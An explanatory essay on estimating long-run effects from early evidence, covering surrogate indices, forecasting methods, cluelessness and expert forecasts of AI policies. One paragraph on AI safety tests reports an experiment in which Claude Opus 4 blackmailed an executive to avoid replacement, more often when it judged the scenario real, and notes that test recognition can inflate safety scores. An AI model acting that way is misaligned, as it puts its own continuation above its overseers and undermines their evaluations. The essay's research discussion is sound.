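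A hidden common cause of the early and late outcomes can also distort the estimate. Parents who encourage their children may raise both their test scores and their chance of finishing school, so a better maths score looks more helpful in the old records than it is. Similarly, a change to a website could increase early engagement but reduce the number of users who stay in the long run. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) discusses this pattern, known as the surrogate paradox. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes a related source of overestimates. If high-scoring pupils later received scholarships, the rule would attribute the scholarships' effects to the test scores.

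Measuring more early outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible, because fewer paths from the intervention to the late outcome go unobserved. But Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions cannot be tested with the two datasets alone, because a test requires the late results that the method is meant to replace.

### A job-training programme in California

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a late-1980s trial whose long-run results they already had. The trial was of GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, where GAIN encouraged people to take any job they could get, it raised the average employment rate over the next nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

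The researchers set aside Riverside's late results and used data on 13,725 people in three other counties to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predict employment over nine years. They then estimated Riverside's nine-year effect from its early data.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect on employment so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate of the nine-year effect (points) |
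|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index estimated the nine-year effect almost exactly, while assuming that the early effect would last would have led to an overestimate of more than 80%. The index's standard error was 0.6 points, half that of the direct nine-year estimate, because it excludes changes in later employment that are unrelated to early outcomes.

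An analyst working in 1990 would not have known that six quarters were enough and that one or three were not, although the estimate leveled off after six quarters, which might have been a clue. Athey and colleagues also used the late results to check the assumptions. With three quarters of data or fewer, surrogacy clearly failed for employment. With six quarters, they found no significant violation of surrogacy, but people in Riverside had slightly lower long-run employment than people elsewhere with the same early record, so the counties were not fully comparable.

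The accuracy of the estimate depended heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of early outcomes that have matched late results in past trials, so that someone evaluating a new job-training programme could use a set from it.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also reports that, after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on a company's actual revenue over 18 months.

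### Nine long trials

Bernard and colleagues tested the method more widely, on nine trials in poorer countries with results from 5 to 20 years after the start. The interventions included cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming pills in Kenya. For each trial, the researchers hid the late results, estimated them from earlier survey rounds and compared the estimates with the actual results. They used the trial's own control group to learn how early outcomes predict late ones, so the people in the two datasets were more alike than they would usually be in a real application.

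The true effects averaged 0.105 SD, and the estimates were about 0.05 SD too low on average. The researchers tried five prediction methods, from using a single early outcome to machine learning, and all five underestimated the effects. When Bernard reanalysed eight of the trials for Rethink Priorities, the average shortfall was 0.047 SD, with a standard error of 0.027, so chance could still explain it.

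The early surveys likely missed some of the ways the intervention works. Deworming, for example, might raise adult income by keeping children in school and by improving their social skills. If the surveys recorded only schooling, the index would miss the rest of the gain. The predictions for individuals also varied much less than the real outcomes, which Bernard and colleagues consider a second cause. This need not bias the estimate by itself. Any imperfect prediction varies less than the outcome, and individual errors can cancel out across a group unless the intervention works partly in ways the surveys missed.

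A surrogate estimate is an unreliable lower bound on the true effect, although Bernard and colleagues suggest treating it as a reasonable one. In the reanalysis, the errors had a mean of −0.047 SD and a standard deviation of 0.133 SD. If they are normally distributed, more than a third of the estimates are too high.

Adding 0.047 SD to every estimate would correct the average but not the individual estimates, because larger effects had larger errors. A true effect of 0.3 SD typically produced an estimate of about 0.09, and the correction would raise that only to about 0.14. It could also make a useless programme look worthwhile.

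Analysts can't easily tell which estimates to trust, either. The correlation between predicted and actual late outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92, but estimates with higher correlations were not less biased. A model may predict income well from things the programme doesn't change, yet still estimate the programme's effect badly. Estimates for simple interventions, such as a cash grant that is the same for everyone, were too low by 0.016 SD, compared with 0.093 SD for complex ones. With only 16 interventions, that difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, estimates for AI laws are likely to be more biased, because these laws combine many requirements and affect companies in different ways.

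In an earlier test in Colombia, the accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on a single early outcome. Bernard studied payments that encouraged students to stay in school, including a version that offered $300 for entering higher education. He used data on students in one area to predict results in another area 12 years after the programme began. When the early outcomes included whether students had entered higher education by year eight, the estimates were close to the true effects. When he used only secondary-school attendance from earlier years, the estimates fell to about zero, although the true effect of the $300 offer was positive. Adding information about repeated grades, dropping out and finishing secondary school barely helped.

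Bernard concluded that the method worked well over four to five years. It worked poorly over about ten, because fewer useful outcomes were available so early. Part of the success over the shorter period was easy to achieve, since two of the three kinds of payment had no long-term effect. The $300 offer directly rewarded entering higher education, so it could easily have worked in ways that secondary-school attendance didn't measure.

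### A heart drug that improved the surrogate

Recommending a harmful programme is a worse mistake than underestimating a good one. The best-known example comes from heart medicine. Doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so drugs that suppressed those beats seemed likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. Researchers gave 755 patients one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and gave 743 a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that after an average of ten months, the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on the placebo. The organizers stopped the trial early. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* explains that the drugs suppressed the extra beats but also caused fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm. A follow-up trial of a third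 drug ended in 1992, and more of the treated patients died in that trial too.

A surrogate index based on extra heartbeats would have wrongly predicted that the drugs would reduce deaths. More records of untreated patients would only have made that prediction more precise, because the drugs caused the harm and those patients had not taken them. To avoid the mistake, researchers needed to count deaths or find an early sign of the harm itself.

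### What could stand in for AI safety

Nobody can build a surrogate index for AI catastrophe, because the first step in building one requires records of cases in which the late outcome happened. Researchers could build one for something less severe, such as serious accidents in the three years after a model's release. For catastrophe, they could argue that an early measure matters, but they couldn't estimate how much.

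The earliest sign that a testing law is working would be more companies testing their models. But a company that tests only because the law requires it may do so less thoroughly than careful companies that already test, and may move staff from other safety work to do it. More companies would then be testing, with little or no gain in safety.

Counts of AI incidents are closer to the outcome that matters, but they also depend on what share of incidents people report. Suppose a law reduces the true number of incidents from 100 to 80 a year and, by requiring disclosure, raises the share reported from 30% to 60%. The official count rises from 30 to 48, so the law appears to have made things worse. A law that discouraged reporting could make a growing problem appear to shrink. Even a perfect count of small incidents might be of little use for predicting catastrophes if the two have different causes.

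Scores on safety tests are available soonest, often before a model is released. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined language models' results on ordinary ability tests into a single capability score and compared it with the models' results on safety tests. Many of the safety scores rose with general capability. A funder who saw such a score improve could therefore credit a safety research programme with a gain that came from building more capable models.

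Capability could also affect late outcomes by a second path, like the harmful effect of the heart drugs. A more capable model may score higher on a truthfulness test and also be able to do more damage when it misbehaves. Comparing models of similar capability would help separate the effect of a safety method from general progress, but it would not show whether good behaviour in a test carries over to ordinary use.

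A 2025 experiment gives reason to doubt that safety scores predict how a model will behave in use. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed AI models in a fictional company where a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that the scenario was a test, and in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the scenario was real. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs may explain part of the gap. But if recognizing a test makes a model behave better, training that helps it recognize tests will raise its safety scores without making it safer in use.

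Developers can also train models to do well on a particular test. Athey and colleagues describe the same problem in advertising, where clicks may predict purchases until someone designs an advertisement that attracts clicks from people who don't want the product. They suggest adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website. Evaluators of AI models could similarly combine public tests, tests that developers have not seen, and samples of behaviour in ordinary use.

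Researchers could check whether safety scores predict incidents by recording each model's score at release and later comparing incident rates among the models' users. The comparison would be hard to interpret because developers fix or hold back models that score badly. The released models would have fairly similar scores, so a useful safety test might appear to predict nothing.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

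When the outcome may never arrive and no surrogate is trustworthy, an organization may have to ask people for their judgement. It can't reward accuracy directly, because it has no result to score them against. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes a substitute. An organizer divides people with good forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to study the question carefully and answer honestly, the best way to match its answer is to do the same.

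Karger and colleagues first tried this on ten questions with answers due in less than a month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They recruited 1,284 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups, which could win a prize for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. Compared with the lottery group's mean error, the median error was 0.53 standard deviations lower with the accuracy prize, 0.52 lower with the matching prize and 0.34 lower with the lottery. The lottery group's median was below its own mean because a few very large errors had raised the mean. Chance could explain the difference between the two prizes, but not the matching prize's advantage over the lottery. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people considered likely, the matching prize worked slightly less well than the accuracy prize.

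In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method to forecast how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. Two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records predicted deaths with and without each one. They were told to assume that each policy took effect immediately with everything else unchanged, so they did not have to consider what might lead a government to adopt it. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Both expected some of the largest reductions from a package of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. Their combined forecast was that this package would prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020.

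Later research supported some of the forecasters' rankings, including the low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to their ranking of a stay-at-home order as the best single policy, though the order they considered was stricter than most that American states had imposed.

Agreement between the teams is weak evidence of accuracy, because reciprocal scoring does not penalize errors the teams share. If both overestimate a law's effect by three percentage points, their forecasts match as well as if both were right. The COVID-19 forecasters' predictions of total deaths show how large such an error can be. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. A forecaster who expected the actual totals would probably have earned less by reporting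 them.

Forecasters could also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize if their answers match. All three could win by answering zero. The proposed remedy is to include at least one person who will certainly research the question, and to tell the others so. This discourages laziness but doesn't correct honest mistakes that everyone makes. Some forecasters may also misreport their beliefs. Of the 19 who completed a survey after the COVID-19 exercise, seven said they had sometimes given answers that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

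In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers, for judging long-range risks and the measures that might reduce them. Shared error is a particular danger with this method. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI hardly any chance of winning Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025. A superforecaster who thought it likely, and whose pay depended on matching the others, would have earned most by hiding that view. Pairing superforecasters with AI experts would not solve the problem, because each person would earn most by reporting what they expected the other group to say.

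## How much weight a forecast deserves as the horizon lengthens

Anyone using an estimate of a late effect has to decide how much to trust it, whether it comes from a surrogate index or a panel of forecasters. A forecast for two years ahead usually deserves more trust than one for twenty, and a simple model can be used to calculate how much more. Duncan Webb introduced the model in 2021, and Bernard estimated its parameters from real trials in a report for Rethink Priorities.

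### A formula for the weight

Before seeing any forecast about an intervention, a person has some idea of how large such effects usually are. Statisticians call this starting belief a *prior*. In Webb's model the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, so benefit and harm are equally likely and small effects are likelier than large ones. Its variance, V, measures how much true effects differ from one intervention to another. A forecast is the true effect plus an error, which averages zero and has variance N. The best estimate of the effect is the forecast multiplied by this weight:

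weight = V / (V + N)

Multiplying a forecast by a weight w keeps only a share w of its noise, but it also removes a share 1 − w of the true effect. If true effects have variance V and the noise has variance N, the expected squared error is (1 − w)²V + w²N. This is smallest when (1 − w)V = wN, which gives w = V/(V + N). When the noise varies as much as true effects do, the weight is one half. As the horizon lengthens, N grows and the weight falls toward zero.

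A prior can also centre on a base rate other than zero, and the base rate then receives the weight not given to the forecast. For example, suppose a forecast of 0.3 SD deserves a weight of 75% and the base rate is 0.06 SD, the average effect in large education trials. The combined estimate is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.06, or 0.24 SD.

The formula corrects only for noise, so forecasts that are too optimistic on average, as the behavioural scientists' were, need a separate correction first. Bernard could remove the average error from his forecasts because he already had the results, but nobody has such results for AI laws. A considered forecast may already include some shrinkage toward the prior, in which case applying the formula would count the prior twice.

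Bell curves make the arithmetic easy, but less precise evidence also moves an estimate less under a wider class of priors. Vaeth (2026) proves this in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* for priors that are symmetric and *log-concave*, which means roughly that they have a single peak and thin tails. Someone who expects AI to go either very well or very badly has a prior with two peaks, which falls outside this class. Bernard thinks it is hard to say in advance how such a prior would change his conclusions.

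### How fast the noise grows

Bernard measured the noise in the surrogate-index forecasts for eight of the long trials. The horizon here is the time between the last survey the forecast used and the result it predicted.

Comparing the errors of short-range and long-range forecasts could mislead if one set of questions is harder than the other. For example, deworming pills' effect on height may be easier to predict than their effect on income, so long-range forecasts would look deceptively good if they happened to be about height. Forecasters' choice of questions could also distort the comparison. Prieto suggested in 2022 that grantmaking staff may avoid long-range forecasts about things that look hopeless to predict, which could explain why their accuracy hardly varied with the horizon.

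Bernard therefore compared forecasts of the same result made over different horizons. For example, the index can predict deworming's effect on income after ten years from surveys up to year two, a horizon of eight years, or up to year six, a horizon of four. The question is equally difficult both times, so its difficulty can't explain a difference in error.

In these comparisons, the variance of the noise grew by 0.0009 a year. At that rate it reaches 0.018 after 20 years, a typical error of about 0.13 SD. Bernard set V to 0.054, the variance of the effects the trials eventually measured. A 20-year forecast should therefore get a weight of 0.054/(0.054 + 0.018), or 75%. The weight falls to 10% after 561 years and to 1% after 6,168 years.

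| Yearly growth in noise | Weight at 20 years | Weight at 100 years | Years until the weight is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 (same question, best estimate) | 75% | 38% | 561 |
| 0.0031 (same question, top of the 95% interval) | 47% | 15% | 158 |
| 0.0026 (all questions together, best estimate) | 51% | 17% | 187 |
| 0.0058 (all questions together, top of the 95% interval) | 32% | 9% | 84 |

The 95% interval around the figure of 0.0009 runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are also compatible with no growth in noise. Bernard expects more data to rule that out, since it would be strange if distant results were as easy to predict as near ones. Across all horizons, the forecasts' errors had a standard deviation of 0.133 SD. If noise stayed at that level forever, a forecast at any horizon would deserve a weight of about 75%. So even if one of these simple trends held for a century, the weight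 at 100 years could be anything from 9% to 75%.

That level of error also suggests that the table gives too much weight to short-horizon forecasts. Bernard's calculation starts with no noise at a horizon of zero, so it gives a one-year forecast a weight of 98%.

The choice of V matters as much as the growth of the noise. A variance of 0.054 means that effects typically differ by about 0.23 SD from one intervention to another. If a funder's options typically differ by only 0.1 SD, V is 0.01 and the weight at 20 years falls from 75% to 36%. V may also change with the horizon. If people are less sure how large effects usually are in the distant future, V grows, and if it grows in proportion to the noise, the weight stays the same. A commenter on Bernard's report argued that V should instead shrink, because most actions make less difference in ten million years than in ten. The weight would then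 fall faster than in the table.

### Why twenty years of trials say little about centuries

Only one of the eight trials, on deworming in Kenya, lasted longer than 12 years, so any figure for a horizon of a century or more depends on assuming that the noise keeps growing in the same way. Bernard also tried two other assumptions. If the noise grows faster and faster, the weight falls to 10% after 68 years, and if its growth slows down, after 13,276 years. He chose the shapes of these curves himself because there were too few data to estimate them.

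The trials probably understate the growth even over 20 years. The surrogate index was built with hindsight, which Bernard's human forecasters also had, because its data came from untreated groups who had already lived through the later years. If a recession had weakened the link between schooling and income, the data would have reflected it. Trials chosen for a long follow-up may also have more predictable effects.

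The trials also concerned health, schooling and income, and the relationships among these change little from one decade to the next, while AI changes much faster. For AI laws, the 75% figure at 20 years is therefore better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

There is almost no evidence about the accuracy of forecasts made a century ahead. The philosopher Christian Tarsney wrote in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) that he knew of no data set of forecasts with horizons longer than a century. The nuclear forecasts of 1997 included the chance of nuclear war within 50 and 100 years, but those don't come due until 2047 and 2097.

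Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of experts in his early research "declined toward chance five years out". Tarsney points out that the experts were still better than chance at that point, and in Tetlock's later study, specialists on nuclear weapons did much better than chance over 25 years. How quickly accuracy falls depends heavily on the subject, so no single rate of decline could apply to a century of AI policy.

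The distant future can matter a lot in total even if each distant year gets little weight, because it contains so many years. Suppose an intervention is forecast to produce a benefit of 1 unit every year forever. If the noise grows by 0.0009 a year, the weighted benefits add up to about 59 units over the first century, 172 over the first thousand years and 307 over the first ten thousand, and the total never stops growing. If the noise growth instead speeds up so that the weight falls to 10% after 68 years, the total for all time is only about 37 units. Twenty years of data aren't enough to tell these two cases apart.

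### Cluelessness

If a forecast deserves 10% of the weight, the prior gets the other 90%. Judgements about the far future therefore depend mostly on the assumptions made when forecasts carry little information, and philosophers have debated whether any such assumptions are justified.

James Lenman argued in 2000 that nobody can know the overall consequences of what they do. He was arguing against *consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* summarize the argument. Many acts affect who will be born, and each new person affects who is born later, so the effects spread without end and the foreseeable ones are "a drop in the ocean". If an act is right only when its actual consequences are best, hardly anyone can tell whether they are acting rightly. It would even be unclear whether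 Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Because he clearly did, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that even trivial acts can have lasting effects. A man who helps an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives that day, and so everything that child and its descendants do. Some philosophers hoped that such effects would fade over time, but Greaves replies that an act affects the identities of more people with each generation.

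Good and bad effects do not cancel out either. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total's typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 8 units after 100 effects to about 80 after 10,000. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the woman will turn out better for the world.

She argues that the choice is still possible, because a person can choose by expected consequences instead of actual ones. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. These possibilities get equal probabilities and cancel out, so the comparison depends only on the benefit to the woman. In Webb's terms, the person has no useful forecast of the distant effects and falls back on a prior of zero.

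Lenman anticipated this reply. The reply relies on a *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours one over another, and that principle can give contradictory answers. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book could give "red" a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, but they could also list ten colours and give "red" one tenth. Greaves agrees that the principle fails as a general rule, but she argues that some restricted version must be sound, since doctors rely on similar reasoning when they draw conclusions from medical trials. Her argument is convincing for the woman at the roadside, where the two sets of stories are mirror images.

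We cannot assume that indirect effects cancel out when there are specific reasons to expect large ones in both directions and no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves calls this *complex* cluelessness, as opposed to the *simple* cluelessness of cases like the woman at the roadside. Her main example is giving money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Foreign-funded health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. Greaves adds that any large government policy, such as going to war or raising taxes, raises the same problem.

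Suppose an AI testing law would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points if developers stay and comply, but raise it by 1 point if it drives development to places with weaker safeguards. If the probability that it drives development away is q, the expected change is 3q − 2 points, so the law reduces the risk on balance only if q is below two thirds. If a forecaster can only narrow q to between 50% and 80%, the expected change could be anywhere from a reduction of 0.5 points to an increase of 0.4.

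One response is that a rational person must settle on a single probability and act on it. A legislator who picks 60% expects the law to cut the risk by 0.2 points and votes for it. A colleague with the same evidence picks 70%, expects it to raise the risk by 0.1 points, and votes against it. Greaves explores the alternative that they should keep the whole range of probabilities. A permissive rule would then allow either vote, but that would make the decision like choosing between two equally good options, which most people do without discomfort. She tentatively prefers the view that there may be no definite fact about which vote is permissible.

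Greaves also doubts how serious the problem is, because choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* is more pessimistic. It argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so the principle of indifference does not resolve the problem even in the cases she considers simple.

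The distinction is useful in practice, whatever its philosophical standing. Researchers can study whether strict rules drive companies abroad, but they can't investigate whether delaying a pedestrian will eventually lead to a dictator. If their findings narrowed q to between 50% and 60%, both legislators would have reason to vote for the law.

### Changes that last

Predictions about the size of an effect get worse with time, but some changes might last. If humanity avoids extinction this century, that makes a difference in every later year when humanity would otherwise have been extinct. Tarsney examines whether such lasting changes can still justify *longtermism*, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future.

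Tarsney considers interventions that try to put the world into one state instead of another, such as civilization surviving instead of dying out. The difference lasts until some event makes the earlier choice irrelevant. For example, a later catastrophe could destroy the civilization anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could evolve and take its place. Tarsney assumes that such events occur at a constant rate of r a year, so the difference has a probability of e^(−rt) of lasting t years. At a rate of one event per 10,000 years, it has a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, whereas Bernard's formula gives a forecast that far ahead a weight of only about 6%. Tarsney's figure is much higher because a forecaster in his model only has to predict whether anything has undone the difference, not the size of the effect in each distant year.

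Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. The money buys about 10,000 years of healthy life if it goes to public health in poor countries. By his deliberately low estimate, spending it on preventing extinction raises the chance that civilization survives the next thousand years by at least 2 in 100 trillion. He gets this figure by assuming that humanity could lower the risk by one percentage point if it worked on nothing else for a thousand years, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that work.

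If humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually, the extinction grant is worth 0.00012 years of healthy life for every year that the difference lasts. To match the health grant, the difference would have to last about 83 million years on average, so the rate r would have to be about 0.000000012. If humanity spreads to other stars, far more lives are at stake, so the extinction grant does better whenever r is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. Tarsney finds a rate that low plausible but not obvious, and no data bear on it directly.

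Most policies are easier to reverse than extinction. A policy makes a lasting difference only if the state it creates is stable and the state it replaces would have been stable too. Tarsney thinks that reforms of institutions and values often fail this test, because later generations can undo them or would have made them anyway. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a legislature will repeal an AI law, or would have passed the same law that year if today's vote had failed. The chance that today's vote still makes a difference is about 36% after 20 years and under 1% after a century.

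Even for extinction, the case for longtermism may depend on very small probabilities. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that humanity settles other stars and, if it does, one chance in a thousand that r is a millionth or less. Tarsney calculates that this alone makes the extinction grant worth 47 times the health grant. But nearly all of that value depends on a one-in-a-million case, and also on the tiny chance that the money prevents extinction. He calls the willingness to act on such odds fanaticism and leaves open whether it is a mistake.

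This result depends partly on Tarsney's low estimate of what the money achieves. Todd estimated in 2017 that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which implies that $1 million reduces it by one in ten million, five million times Tarsney's figure. With Todd's estimate, the difference would have to last only about 17 years on average to match the health grant, even if humanity never left Earth. The comparison therefore depends at least as much on how much the money reduces the risk as on events millions of years away.

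Tarsney assumes that the money lowers the risk and that people can put precise probabilities on outcomes, which Greaves questions in complex cases. If a safety programme is as likely to raise the risk of extinction as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero however long the difference lasts. If it raises the risk on balance, the harm persists too. A funder would therefore still need an ordinary forecast of the programme's impact over the coming decades.

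## What experts expect AI policies to do

Researchers have collected a few forecasts of what particular AI measures would do over the next several years. One early set came from a two-day workshop that Metaculus ran in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part. An average of five or six people answered each question, and the published figures are the medians of their answers.

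One policy would stop language models from calling themselves through their own programming interfaces. The worry was that a model acting as an agent could use such calls to rewrite the software around it and so keep improving itself. Participants gave such self-improvement a 90% chance of happening without the rule, 67% with it, and 60% if the United States also banned the open release of powerful models. They also thought that limiting the computing power used in training would raise the chance of more than ten developers being at the frontier in 2030 from 51% to 68%, because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more of it.

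These numbers are fragile. Participants saw an even chance of more than ten developers near the frontier in 2030, but they also expected only about four when AI becomes as transformative as the industrial revolution, with an upper quartile of seven. These forecasts are hard to reconcile unless the two dates are far apart or different people answered each question.

Some of the workshop's state forecasts can now be checked. Participants gave a 15% chance that the United States would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, which probably counts, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Participants also gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, by 2027, and open models have since passed it. Neither result tests a forecast of a policy's effect. For the rule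 on self-calls, at most one of the two figures can ever be tested.

### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

Workshop participants thought limits on computing power had a 30% chance of being adopted by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and a 10% chance otherwise. If danger makes a policy more likely, futures with the policy will be more dangerous on average than futures without it, so comparing the two will make the policy look worse than it is.

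Suppose the world is either dangerous or calm, and governments are considering a treaty on AI.

| World | Probability | Chance that the treaty passes | Catastrophe risk without the treaty | Catastrophe risk with the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 20% | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Calm | 80% | 10% | 2% | 1% |

The chance that the world is dangerous and the treaty passes is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The chance that the world is calm and the treaty passes is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. So if the treaty passes, the chance that the world is dangerous is two in three, and the risk of catastrophe is (0.16 × 5% + 0.08 × 1%)/0.24, or 3.7%. If the treaty fails, the chance that the world is dangerous is only about one in 19, and the risk of catastrophe is (0.04 × 10% + 0.72 × 2%)/0.76, or 2.4%. An accurate forecaster would say that catastrophe is likelier if the treaty passes, even though the treaty halves the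 risk in both worlds.

Forecasters can fix this by estimating the risk in each world separately, then weighting the worlds by their overall probabilities, 20% and 80%, both with and without the treaty. The risk is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8% with the treaty and 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% without it, so the treaty lowers the risk by 1.8 percentage points.

This works only if the forecaster accounts for everything that influences both the treaty and the risk. In practice, forecasters may see only a sign of danger, such as a serious accident. Suppose an accident happens in 70% of dangerous worlds and 20% of calm ones, and has no effect of its own. A forecaster who groups worlds by whether an accident has happened, instead of how dangerous they are, estimates a risk of 3.25% with the treaty and 2.5% without it. The treaty still appears to raise the risk by 0.75 percentage points, compared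 with 1.25 before the correction.

Overlooking a factor that affects both the risk and whether a policy passes can also make the policy look more effective than it is. Suppose trust between governments is equally likely to be high or low. With high trust, the catastrophe risk is 2% and a treaty passes 80% of the time, while with low trust, the risk is 6% and a treaty passes 20% of the time. Even if the treaty does nothing, the risk will be 2.8% when it passes and 5.2% when it doesn't.

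Forecasters can also correct for too many factors. If a treaty works by reducing the number of dangerous training runs, comparing worlds with the same number of these runs will hide its benefit.

The workshop's forecasts for the rule on self-calls have a similar problem. Participants gave the rule a 7% chance of passing by 2027, and a 5% chance of passing together with the ban on open release. If those figures are taken literally, the ban accompanies the rule five times out of seven, so the 67% mostly describes the effect of both measures together. To be consistent with the other forecasts, the rule alone would have to leave the chance of self-improvement at about 85%, a reduction of five or six points instead of 23. The 85% is a rough estimate, because medians from small groups needn't be exactly consistent with each other.

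Forecasts that depend on the pace of AI can be misread in the same way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly to 2030, and a 2% chance if it progresses slowly. A law that slows AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by eight percentage points. Slow progress in the forecast might reflect powerful AI being harder to build than people thought, which a law can't bring about.

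Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes regulating AI companies based on such forecasts, including the probability of a biological disaster given that a company deploys its model. If companies deploy only models they believe are safe, this probability will be lower than the risk of deploying a model regardless of what the company believes. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to specify which of the two it is asking for.

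### Prediction markets on policies

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 4 cents implies a probability of about 4%. A conditional market refunds everyone if its condition isn't met. With the treaty above, contracts on a catastrophe would trade at about 3.7 cents in the market conditional on the treaty passing and 2.4 cents in the one conditional on it failing. A legislator who thought the treaty caused this difference would vote against it, even though it halves the risk.

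Better-informed traders would not correct these prices. A trader might know that the risk would be 1.8% if governments adopted the treaty regardless of how dangerous the world was, and so sell contracts at 2 cents. But the trades stand only if the treaty passes, which happens mostly in dangerous worlds, so the trader would pay out an average of 3.7 cents per contract.

Alexander explains that traders can't bet on the causal question instead, because a market can pay out only on events people can observe. The forecasting researchers he spoke to were not enthusiastic about telling an AI system to answer that question either.

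A market could measure a policy's effect if chance decided whether the policy came into force. If a coin toss decided the treaty, the treaty would be equally likely in both worlds, and the prices would be 1.8 and 3.6 cents. But governments won't leave a treaty to chance. Winners in a market on catastrophe may also be unable to collect or spend their money, which would push prices below the true probability.

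### Economic policies considered in isolation

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people directly what effects six policies would have. They told respondents to consider each policy "in isolation" and to ignore the conditions under which the government might adopt it. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it.

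Respondents estimated how much each policy would change annual US GDP growth and the share of adults who work or are looking for work. They gave one estimate for the pace of AI progress they expected and another for rapid progress. The table shows the economists' median estimates for 2030, in percentage points, for four of the policies. It shows both estimates where they differ.

| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on share in the labour force | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
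|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining grants for displaced workers | +0.1 to +0.2 | +0.5 to +1 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Higher and longer unemployment benefits | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| $1,000 a month for every adult | 0 | −2 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| A guaranteed federal job | 0 | +1 to +2 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The fifth policy, a federal programme to speed up AI research at a cost of 0.4% of GDP a year, had the largest expected effect on growth, 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. The economists' median estimate for the sixth, a tax on heavy electricity use by AI, was zero on both measures, though some may have expected a gain and others a loss.

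Economists' support for a policy had little to do with these estimates. They expected the job guarantee to bring the most people into the labour force, yet few wanted it. Most favoured better unemployment benefits, which they expected to have no effect on either measure, and some said such benefits would help keep society stable. So polling experts on which policies they support is a poor substitute for asking what they think the policies will do.

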